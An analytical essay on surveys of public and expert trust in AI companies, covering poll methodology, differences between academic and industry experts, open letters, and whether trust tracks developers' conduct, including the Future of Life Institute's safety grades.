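Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows one direct comparison. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the opposite. At the end of September the figures were 53% and 34%. With about 1,400 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be around four points, so there is no sign that the alarm made people more pessimistic on this measure. But the question concerns daily life, so people could become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer.

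The same September poll found that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. These are the most relevant figures from the period, but they can't show the effect of the alarm without a reading from before it. Similarly, nearly three in four people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm, but it is unclear whether this opinion was new.

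The questions in two polls on the pace of AI development are too different to show whether opinion changed between February and September. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% said much the same in an AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the Pew poll, 16% chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" was about 75% in February and 66% in September.

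Navigator Research repeated its own question about whether people view AI favourably, with these net results:

| Net favourability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | – | −9 | +1 |
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

Republicans and older men returned almost exactly to their December levels, so September was the exception. The warnings may have frightened people briefly. President Trump then held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves, which may have reassured Republicans in particular.

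Chance could also have produced much of this swing. If each survey interviewed about 1,000 people, with a design effect like Pew's, the margin of error on a change in net score would be about ten points for the whole sample, roughly the size of the change Navigator found. The margins for Republicans and older men would be wider. These two groups also overlap, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

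Even a real change in favourability would not be a change in trust. Navigator's respondents were about evenly divided on AI but viewed the best-known AI executives unfavourably.

Concern became more partisan than usual on some questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in September. Yet in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Navigator found that 44% trusted neither or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Opinions that aren't tied to a party may be easier for events or campaigns to change.

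### Whether individuals changed their minds

Pew's totals for companies are compatible with almost any amount of individual change. The same 59% of people may have lacked confidence both times. At the other extreme, all 41% who had not expressed distrust in 2024 could have become distrustful while an equal number moved the other way, in which case 82% of adults would have changed their position.

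The party figures narrow this range a little. If nobody changed party and sampling error is ignored, at least 7% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats, or about 6% of all adults, must have switched between trusting and not trusting companies. For the government, the minimum is about 14% of all adults. The true figures could be far higher.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years changed little between August 2025 (51%) and November (54%). The report calls opinions "firmly held" and suggests that attitudes may be hardening. But the two surveys used separate samples of about 1,100 people, so they can't show how firmly anyone holds an opinion. The stable totals also hide differences by gender, since the share rose from 51% to 59% among women and fell from 52% to 49% among men.

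Interviewing the same people twice would help, but it would exaggerate how many had changed their minds. Suppose nobody's attitude changes, but in each interview every person has a 10% chance of giving an answer on the wrong side, through carelessness or indecision. Then 18% of people (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) would appear to have switched.

Three interviews make it possible to separate real change from this noise. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between people's first and second answers, r₂₃ between their second and third, and r₁₃ between their first and third. Random errors weaken all three correlations equally, while real change accumulates, so it weakens r₁₃ most. If the question is equally reliable each time and the errors are unrelated, and if where people move next depends only on where they are now, then

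reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃.

With made-up correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, reliability is 0.72. People's real attitudes in the first two interviews would then correlate at 0.6 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.83, so the attitudes would have been considerably more stable than the answers.

Pew is well placed to do this because it keeps a panel and has asked identical questions twice. A third round would allow the calculation for anyone who answered all three. The results would still leave out people who had quit the panel, and by August 2024 only 40% of those who had agreed to join were still active. If distrustful people are quicker to leave, the results could make trust look higher and steadier than it is.

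### How much stability a legal rule would need

Gallup found that 21% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2023, 31% in 2025, and 27% in 2026. A law that let companies deploy advanced AI only in years when this figure was at least 30% would have blocked deployment in 2023, allowed it in 2025, and blocked it again in 2026, even if a company's behavior had not changed. Because the question doesn't name any company, each company's permission would also have depended on the reputation of all the others.

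A rule with a 50% threshold would have produced the same decision every year, because trust never came near that level. The closer trust is to the threshold, the more stable it must be for the rule to be reliable. Gallup's figure has moved by four or five points a year on average, so any threshold within five points of the current level is unreliable even for an annual decision.

Legislators could reduce the instability by averaging polls, since averaging four of equal size would halve the sampling error. They could also set a lower threshold for withdrawing permission than for granting it. If companies needed 30% to gain permission and 20% to keep it, they would have qualified in 2025 and kept their permission in 2026. But both methods respond slowly to bad news, so a developer caught hiding a dangerous fault might keep benefiting from trust that people had expressed before they learned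 of the fault.

Averaging does little to smooth out shifts that last as long as a presidency. Any five-year licence would span a presidential election, after which the two parties' supporters might swap opinions of the regulator again. A rule that required support from both parties would be especially vulnerable. Such a rule might bar companies whenever more than 60% of either party lacked confidence in them. On Pew's figures, companies would have passed in August 2024, when the shares were 60% and 59%, but failed in February 2026, when 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. The national share was 59% both times.

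A measure of trust that never fell would also be flawed, because it could not show that a developer had become less trustworthy. A licensing rule would need a measure that stays steady when the president changes but drops when a company conceals a failed safety test.

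## What AI experts think, and how they differ from the public

Many people who rate AI companies in polls know very little about them. AI experts know more, so a government might give their trust more weight. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These figures are close, but the experts disagreed a great deal among themselves, and the 55% depends on which experts answered.

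### Who counts as an expert

AI experts include people who build models, test them for dangers, study their effects on society or draft laws about them. A computer vision researcher may understand neural networks very well but not know whether a particular company keeps its safety promises, while a policy specialist may have read all those promises but be unable to judge the tests behind them.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers to predict how AI would develop. They acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI researchers' expertise is similarly limited when judging whether to trust AI developers, since someone can publish a good machine learning paper without knowing how a company's board responds to bad news.

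Survey researchers usually define experts by what they have published or presented, because conferences and journals publish their names. Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the largest on machine learning, two on ethics and fairness (FAccT and AIES), and business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York.

The choice of conferences affects whose opinions a survey collects. Grace and colleagues recruited from major AI conferences and journals. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that their survey left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Researchers who study AI's harms might well trust its developers less than researchers who work on improving its performance.

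O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) took names for their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), from a public repository of research papers rather than from selected conferences, partly because researchers at companies use the repository too. They found 165,226 people with papers in four AI-related categories. Even so, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

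All of these methods miss people who don't publish. An engineer who tests a developer's unreleased models for an employer that keeps the results secret may know more than anyone about whether that developer is careful, but won't be on a list of authors. The lists do include many beginners, and 40% of the experts in Pew's survey were students.

### Why nobody can weight a survey of experts

Weighting a survey sample requires knowing the makeup of the whole population, but no census of AI experts exists, so nobody knows what share of them are women, students or company employees. Of Pew's 1,013 experts, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% worked at a private company. Those shares might match those of the whole field or be far off.

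Pew did not weight the experts' answers. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy says "No" when asked whether the results represent all AI experts; they represent only those who responded. The 3.1-point margin of error Pew gives for the experts accounts only for random sampling error.

Few of the people invited to these surveys take part. Pew identified 8,377 possible experts and got answers from 12% of them, even after it began offering a $25 gift card. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the share who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people in the final data are 4.3% of those invited.

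A low response rate doesn't prove that a result is wrong. The size of the error depends on how much the people who answered differ from those who didn't:

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure).

Suppose distrust of companies is ten percentage points more common among experts who answer surveys than among those who don't. A survey with a 12% response rate would overstate distrust by 8.8 points, and raising the rate to 17% would reduce the error to 8.3 points. When most people don't answer, a slightly higher response rate makes little difference. The error depends almost entirely on whether people's reasons for answering are related to their distrust.

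Mitchell suspects that surveys like the one by Grace and colleagues attract junior people with less email, and people keen to share their views. She ignored her own invitation to that survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. The large share of students in Pew's sample fits her guess, although students also write many conference papers. Neither her guess nor the share of students shows whether the missing experts trust companies more or less. Senior researchers may have worked closely with companies and come to respect them, or to know their faults.

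Pew's survey of the public has an even lower overall response rate (3%), but weighting can correct at least some of the resulting error there.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the US public in 2018, and in autumn 2019 they and several colleagues put a similar question to researchers. They invited 3,030 people who had published papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 (17%) took part. The researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The table compares their average scores with the public's.

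| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies | 0.98 | 1.33 | −0.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 | +0.68 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | −0.83 |

Of the military, tech companies and the UN, the public trusted the military most and the UN least. The researchers ranked the three in the opposite order, and they gave tech companies a lower score than the public did.

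The two surveys' questions differed slightly. The public rated their "confidence" in the military to develop AI and in the UN to manage it. Different wording might raise or lower all of one group's scores, but it is less likely to have raised the UN's score by two thirds of a point while lowering the military's by even more.

Nationality could explain some of the difference. NeurIPS and ICML attract researchers from around the world, and a researcher in Paris or Beijing has less reason than an American to trust the US military. The gap for tech companies is also the smallest of the three, so a change of wording could most easily have produced it.

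These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered three years before ChatGPT's release, when few of the companies they rated sold anything like today's AI models. The survey does show that expert distrust of tech companies predates the current AI boom.

### Experts and the public in Pew's survey

Pew Research Center surveyed the public from 12 to 18 August 2024, and experts living in the US from 14 August to 31 October. Both groups answered the same two questions, with the same answer choices, about confidence in companies and the government. The shares come from the toplines Pew published for each group.

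| Answer | Companies: public | Companies: experts | Government: public | Government: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 16% | 7% | 13% |
| Some | 24% | 27% | 22% | 30% |
| Not too much | 39% | 39% | 41% | 44% |
| None | 20% | 16% | 21% | 9% |
| Not sure | 8% | 1% | 9% | 3% |

More of the public than of experts distrusted companies (59% to 55%), but this gap is barely larger than its margin of error, which would be about 3.5 points if both samples were random. The gap also understates how much the groups differ, because 8% of the public were unsure about companies, compared with only 1% of experts. Among those who gave an opinion, 65% of the public and 56% of experts lacked confidence. Experts were also more likely to have at least some confidence in companies (43% to 32%) and twice as likely to have high confidence.

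Experts were also less likely than the public to have no confidence at all in the government (9% against 21%). As many experts had at least some confidence in the government as in companies.

Even a nine-point gap is much smaller than the gaps between experts' and the public's views of AI itself. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected more benefit than harm.

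Experts can expect AI to do a lot of good and still distrust the companies that build it. They were most optimistic about medical care, where 84% expected a positive effect, compared with 44% of the public. Progress in medicine depends heavily on whether the technology works, which many of these experts are well placed to judge. AI's effect on elections depends more on how people choose to use it, and here the experts were no more hopeful than the public. Among experts, 11% expected a positive effect on elections and 61% a negative one, compared with 9% and 50% of the public.

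Knowing a lot about AI may improve people's opinion of what it can do without much improving their opinion of the people in charge of it. But this doesn't fully explain why experts were far less worried than the public about job losses, which depend on employers' decisions as well as on what AI can do. 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Experts may feel safer because they have rare and valuable skills.

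Experts and the public also agreed about regulation. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI (56% of experts and 58% of the public). Fewer worried that it would go too far, although this was somewhat more common among experts (28%) than among the public (21%).

All these answers predate the 2024 presidential election, after which the public's views shifted along party lines. Experts' views may have shifted too, so their 2024 answers shouldn't be compared with the public's answers from 2026.

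### What researchers told University College London

The UCL survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, had four times as many respondents as Pew's and reached researchers in 92 countries. It found a similar gap in optimism. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Yet the two groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

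The team's published results include no direct question about trust in developers, but some questions are closely related. A majority of researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. This needn't mean that they distrust those people, because someone can trust surgeons and still think they should answer for their mistakes.

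Only a quarter of the researchers thought that AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission first, compared with 37% of the British public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, the share wanting explicit permission is about 49% among both the public and the academics.

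O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI. Nearly 25% of the answers concerned how people use the technology, such as criminals misusing it or users relying on it blindly. Far fewer concerned the companies behind it. The team classified 3.9% of answers under concentration of power, 3.2% under the profit motive and 2.1% under the behaviour of tech companies. Some answers fell into more than one category, so these three make up about 9% of answers at most.

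This result is compatible with widespread distrust of the companies, because a question about a person's single greatest worry doesn't measure their lesser ones. Many of those who worried most about misuse may also have doubted the companies. The result does suggest that most researchers in 2024 did not see the conduct of developers as the main problem with AI.

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and the public samples were British. The team found no substantial differences between the views of UK researchers and those of the rest.

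An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. It also found that researchers tended to attribute public worries to a lack of knowledge, a view known as the "deficit model". That view is hard to defend when it comes to trust in companies, because most of the experts in Pew's survey lacked confidence in them too.

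A third survey suggests that many experts have mixed feelings about AI. Bao and colleagues, as cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw its risks and benefits. About 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public.

### Academics and industry staff

In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This 21-point difference is about five times the gap between experts as a whole and the public. Academics were almost exactly as distrustful as the public, while industry experts were much less so.

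The sample included roughly 670 academics and 210 people at companies. If these were random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.5 points, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the difference. The share who lacked confidence in the government differed by only eight points (56% of academics and 48% of industry staff), just above that margin.

Academics outnumbered industry staff three to one, so their answers largely determined the overall result. If the ratio had been reversed and each group had answered the same way, about 46% of experts would have lacked confidence in companies instead of 55%. The main finding would then have been that experts trust companies much more than the public does. Nobody knows which mix is closer to the real one, so the finding that most experts lack confidence in AI companies applies only to this mostly academic sample.

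"Industry staff" is also a broad group. Pew's private-company experts could work for a bank or a maker of medical software, so we can't tell from their answers what employees of OpenAI or Anthropic think.

### Inside knowledge, self-interest or choice of employer

People who work at AI companies may trust them more because they can see whether colleagues take safety tests seriously and what happens when someone raises a problem, while academics have to rely on publications and the news. If that explains the split, regulators should pay more attention to industry staff.

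But inside knowledge can also reduce trust. One expert at a private company told Pew in an in-depth interview that companies had a great deal of responsibility but gave it too little weight when deciding what to build and how fast to release it. Knowing one company well also reveals little about the others, so an engineer at a careful firm could wrongly assume that its competitors are just as careful.

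The more cynical explanation is self-interest. People at companies were in effect rating their own employers, or at least their own industry. Many may own shares in it, and few people like to think their work is irresponsible. Academics have interests too, since they compete with companies for staff, computing power and influence. They may resent companies as a result, though some also depend on them for funding.

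Several results count against a crude version of this explanation. In Pew's survey, industry staff were not much more enthusiastic about AI than academics. Among industry staff, 63% expected AI to be good for the country and 80% expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 55% and 75% of academics. These gaps are much smaller than the 21-point gap on companies. In the UCL survey, 43% of researchers in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission for training data, almost as many as the 47% in universities, even though such a rule would cost their industry a lot of money. Industry researchers were also more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%).

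Self-interest may still affect answers about a company's character more than answers about policy, because it is easier to support a rule that would cost your employer money than to admit that your employer can't be trusted.

The split could also arise because experts choose jobs that fit the views they already hold. Those who distrust companies may stay at universities, and those who trust them may leave for higher pay. By Pew's figures, about 17% of the academics and industry staff who lacked confidence in companies worked at one, compared with about 33% of the rest. If opinions never changed after people took a job, experts who didn't distrust companies would need to be about twice as likely to end up working for one. That is a strong preference but not an implausible one, since people often turn down employers they disapprove of.

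Sorting could continue after hiring, as disillusioned employees quit and drop out of the industry figures. Some who stay may also be reluctant to criticise their industry in a survey, even an anonymous one.

Choice of employer probably explains much of the difference in trust, because it doesn't require anyone to be biased or have secret information. But a single survey can't separate it from the other explanations. Researchers would have to interview doctoral students before their first jobs and again a few years later. If the students who go to companies already trusted them more, people are choosing employers that match their views. If their trust rises only after they arrive, the cause is what they learned or what they stood to gain. Interviewing them again after they leave would help separate those two causes, since people who quit keep their knowledge but lose their salary. Pew's sample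 included around 400 students, enough to start such a study.

Until someone does this, the split between academics and industry staff gives no reason to think either group has judged the companies correctly. A government that consulted only academics would hear more distrust than one that consulted only industry staff, and neither would know how much of the difference reflected the companies' behaviour.

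### Staff of the leading developers

Staff at the leading developers would be the most informative group to survey, but surveys of them are scarce. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, surveyed experts from academia, civil society groups and laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The experts rated their agreement with a list of safety practices that laboratories might adopt, such as paying outsiders to audit their models.

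On average, the laboratory experts agreed with these practices more than the academics or the civil society groups did, though the difference was not significant for any single practice. This is some evidence against the idea that people inside the laboratories are indifferent to safety. But it doesn't show whether they trust their employers to follow the practices, since an employee might support outside audits because they don't trust their managers to do the checking.

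Surveying a developer's staff directly about trust would be difficult. If the developer ran the survey, employees might doubt that their answers were anonymous, and the company could decide not to publish the results. An outside pollster would need a staff list that only the company has. A regulator could address these problems by requiring access and having an independent body conduct the survey, with questions about specific tasks, such as whether the company would delay a release after a failed safety test.

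### Open letters and signature counts

Without such surveys, people often cite open letters to show what experts think. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

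These signature counts are about as large as Pew's whole sample of experts, but they can't show what share of experts agree, because a letter records only the people who agree with it, at least officially. In Pew's survey, only about 560 experts lacked confidence in companies, half the number who signed the July letter. But the survey also counted about 435 who had at least some confidence, which makes it possible to calculate a percentage.

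If 20,000 people could have signed the July letter, 5.5% of them did. The rest might have disagreed with it, worried about their careers, disliked one sentence, or never seen it. Support among all 20,000 could therefore be anywhere from a little over 5% to nearly 100%.

The meaning of a signature can also be unclear. The July letter asked governments to act, and someone who fully trusted their own employer could have signed it because they feared that competitors would race ahead. Counting its 1,100 signers as distrusting AI developers would therefore be a mistake. The November statement is a more direct judgement of a developer, but The Next Web reported that its signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Some may have thought Anthropic reckless and others hypocritical. The signers also included people from outside the field, such as the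 psychologist Steven Pinker, who are not AI experts in the sense that Pew used.

Organisers of a statement choose its text, its timing and whom to ask to sign. The November statement appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when criticism would attract the most attention. The number of signatures is therefore partly a measure of how well the organisers campaigned, though this doesn't make the criticism false.

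In other ways a letter can be better evidence than a survey. Signers give their names, so readers can check their identity and expertise. Employees who publicly ask for limits on their own industry's work may be risking their careers, which suggests stronger conviction than ticking "not too much" on an anonymous form. A letter can also name a company and give reasons. The November statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and its organisers pointed to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. Readers can check whether the company made that decision, however many people signed.

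A regulator who receives such a letter should therefore investigate its claims and largely ignore the number of signatures. To find out how many experts agree, a pollster could show the text, without the organisers' names, to a random sample of the people eligible to sign and ask them privately whether they agree with it. Asking whether they had already seen the letter would show how many of those who didn't sign were unaware of it.

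## Whether trust tracks how developers behave

Polls could help a regulator judge a developer only if trust depends on what the developer does. The test is whether the trust is warranted, meaning that trustworthiness causes it. The public's trust in a developer to do a task is warranted if people would have trusted the developer less had it done the task worse and everything else stayed the same, including its advertising, its products and the party in the White House.

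Researchers cannot observe how much people would have trusted OpenAI in 2026 if it had been more careless, so they have to look for indirect evidence that trust depends on conduct. If it does, trust should differ between firms with different records on the same task, fall after a real failure, and rise after a real improvement. It should also stay stable when conduct doesn't change, since a score that moves for unrelated reasons will sometimes move in the right direction by chance.

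Trust can also respond to conduct too weakly to be useful. Let ρ be the correlation between trust and conduct across firms, and suppose both follow a bell curve. The chance that the more trusted of two firms is also the better behaved is then

½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π.

If conduct explains half of the variation in trust, ρ is about 0.71 and the chance is 75%. If it explains a tenth, ρ is about 0.32 and the chance is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

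Even an attentive public can react only to what it hears, and developers control much of that information. If two firms each discover a dangerous flaw in a model and only one publishes the finding, that firm could lose trust while the other does not. Trust in the first firm would have fallen after a real failure, as the test requires, but the public would now trust it less than the firm that hid the flaw.

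### What else moves trust

Party loyalty is the clearest case of trust changing for reasons other than developers' conduct. Since 2024, Republicans' distrust of companies that develop and use AI has fallen while Democrats' has risen, although both were judging the same companies. Both parties could be responding honestly to different things, since a firm that moved closer to the administration might look more principled to one and less so to the other. But whether a firm tested a model properly doesn't depend on who is president. Testing can't have both improved and worsened, so at least one party's answers must have changed for some other reason.

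Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2005 study in which people who were more trusting in general saw less risk in technological hazards. Such people would probably rate both careful and reckless developers more generously. This does little harm when the same respondents compare two firms, because it raises both scores, but it matters a lot when someone compares one firm's score with a fixed threshold.

Familiarity distorts comparisons of trust between firms, because few people will say they trust a little-known developer, even if its record is spotless. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training or education were almost twice as likely to trust AI systems as people without it, but such training doesn't necessarily teach people which companies keep their promises.

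Zhang and Dafoe's surveys can't show whether trust in Facebook fell after the Cambridge Analytica leak, or by how much, though a scandal should provide the best evidence that trust tracks conduct. Soon after the leak, more than four in ten of their respondents had no confidence in the company. Confidence was already unusually low in their 2017 pilot, but that survey used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so the two results can't be compared reliably. Other surveys had found that Americans particularly distrusted Facebook with personal data, and that distrust may have been justified even before most of them had heard of Cambridge Analytica.

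Advertising would make a useful control. A campaign changes what people hear about a developer without changing how it tests its models, so any trust the campaign produces is unwarranted. A developer could run a campaign in randomly chosen cities and compare trust there with trust elsewhere to learn how much advertising improves its reputation, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

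### The KPMG and Melbourne model

Gillespie and colleagues, whose survey was a partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG, tried to work out what best predicts trust in AI systems. They used structural equation modelling, which combines answers to related questions into underlying scores and then estimates several linked regressions together. Their model has four predictors:

- Institutional: believing that current laws and safeguards make AI use safe, and having confidence in companies, governments, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public's interest.
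- Benefits: expecting good results from AI.
- Literacy: knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it.
- Risks: concern about what could go wrong.

In the model, trust also predicts acceptance, meaning approval of AI's use in society, with a coefficient of 0.43. A predictor's indirect link with acceptance is its coefficient for trust multiplied by 0.43, and its total link is the sum of the indirect and direct links.

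| Predictor | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Link with acceptance through trust | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The sizes of the coefficients can be compared only if they are standardised. If they are, two people who differ by one standard deviation on the institutional score, but have the same other three scores, would be expected to differ by 0.62 standard deviations in trust. For the same difference in concern about risks, the expected difference in trust is only 0.08 standard deviations.

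Gillespie and colleagues call these predictors "drivers", which suggests that better safeguards would raise trust. But everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that the laws must be adequate. A trusting temperament or a habit of choosing favourable answers could also raise both scores, especially since the model pools 47 countries whose people may use the scales differently. The four predictors explain 79% of the variation in trust. That is remarkably high for a social attitude, probably in part because the institutional questions and the trust questions are so alike.

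The tiny coefficient for risks can also be misread, because it measures only what concern about risks adds after accounting for what a person thinks of the safeguards. People who find AI frightening will often say that the safeguards are too weak, so much of the effect of their fear may be counted under the institutional score. Every coefficient is statistically significant, but that doesn't help, because with 48,340 respondents even a correlation of about 0.015 would be significant.

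The bigger limitation for judging developers is that the model doesn't measure what any company or government did. The institutional score measures beliefs about safeguards, and many of those beliefs can't rest on knowledge of the rules. While 43% of people thought current laws were adequate, only 17% knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so at least 26% thought the laws were adequate without knowing of any. Some may reasonably have assumed that ordinary privacy or consumer law covers AI. But 69% of high earners considered regulation sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners, and better laws alone seem unlikely to explain that gap.

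The outcome is also trust in AI systems. Trust in developers appears only among the predictors, as one part of a score that also includes trust in hospitals. A headline claim that trust in institutions drives trust in AI would therefore not show whether people trust the right developers.

### Trust in companies and support for AI

In studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the institutions behind the technology tended to favour it. Zhang and Dafoe expected to find a similar link between trust in organisations and support for developing AI, but concluded that AI was different.

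They measured support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). They used 10,000 ratings of confidence in organisations to develop AI, five from each respondent. The coefficient was −0.02 for companies, with a standard error of 0.03, and −0.01 for both international bodies and the US government. The results for confidence in organisations to manage AI were similar.

This analysis wasn't planned in advance. Its reference group was universities, non-profits and similar bodies, so each coefficient seems to describe a difference from that group. If so, a coefficient near zero for companies would mean only that trust had about the same relationship with support for companies as for the reference group. Trust might predict support in both cases or in neither.

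Even if Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion is right, it doesn't contradict Gillespie and colleagues, because wanting a technology developed is different from being willing to rely on it. A person might want AI research to go ahead because it could cure diseases, but distrust every company doing it. Respondents had also just read about harmless uses of AI, such as translating languages and blocking spam, which gave them little reason to think about who was in charge. For policymakers, this implies that falling trust in developers need not mean falling support for AI, or the reverse.

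### Assurances and how to test them

Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that they "would be more willing to trust" an AI system if an organisation using it put certain assurances in place. On average 83% agreed, ranging from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria. The right to keep one's data out of the system drew the most agreement, at 86%. Assurance by an independent third party drew the least, at 74%, even though it was the only item that explicitly involved an outside checker.

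These answers are respondents' predictions about themselves, and the question invites a yes, because it would be odd to say that monitoring a system's accuracy would make no difference. In the 17 countries with data for both years, the average rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. This shows a growing demand for assurances, but it doesn't show that anyone's trust rose after receiving them.

The European Union's adoption of its AI Act wasn't enough to reassure Germans about regulation. The Act was adopted between the two surveys, yet the share who thought current regulation adequate fell from 41% to 31%. This is only a rough check on the effect of a new law, because most of the Act's rules didn't apply yet and ChatGPT had also appeared between the surveys, so people may have thought the risks were growing faster than the rules.

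A randomised experiment with three groups could test whether people trust a developer more because it was audited well or simply because it has a safety label. Comparing people who see a label with people who don't would not separate these explanations. All three groups would read about the same invented developer, so that no real firm's reputation affects the results. The first group would be told nothing about audits. The second would be told that the developer passed an audit by a firm it had chosen and whose findings it could delete. The third would be told that the developer passed an audit by inspectors who had full access and could publish whatever they found.

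The gap between the first two groups measures how much the word "audit" alone affects trust. The gap between the second and third measures how much the audit's quality affects trust, and only that effect is warranted. If the weak audit raised trust by ten points and the strong audit added only one more, developers would have a strong incentive to buy the weak one. Each group would need about 1,300 people, as in an experiment on wording.

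The same design works for regulation if an unenforced law replaces the weak audit. Outside the experiment, however, most people would learn that an audit had taken place but not what its terms were. Strong results in the third group would therefore show how an informed public would respond, and the actual public may respond quite differently.

### Grading developers directly

If trust is doubtful evidence of conduct, one alternative is to assess conduct directly. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, included public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged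 their grades.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 (a C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (a C), according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

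An index like this covers things that poll respondents rarely see, such as whether anyone other than the chief executive can stop a release. The reviewers also compared policies with practice. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops people criticising it.

The grades still involve a lot of judgement. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. With seven reviewers, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be statistically distinguishable from zero only if the reviewers' estimates of the gap had a standard deviation below about 0.4 grade points. Some of the reviewers also campaign for AI regulation, which may affect what they count as good conduct but doesn't make them wrong. The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Fortune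 (2025) reported that only five of eight companies had answered the questionnaire for the previous edition, and a company that doesn't answer may have good or bad practices that reviewers can't see.

A poll can measure people's reaction to a developer's conduct only as far as they know about it, so the results can depend on which facts the pollster supplies. Slingshot Strategies found praise for Anthropic after telling poll respondents about the company's limits on military use. The index's reviewers knew about those limits and still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. Slingshot had not told its respondents about those engagements.

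### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

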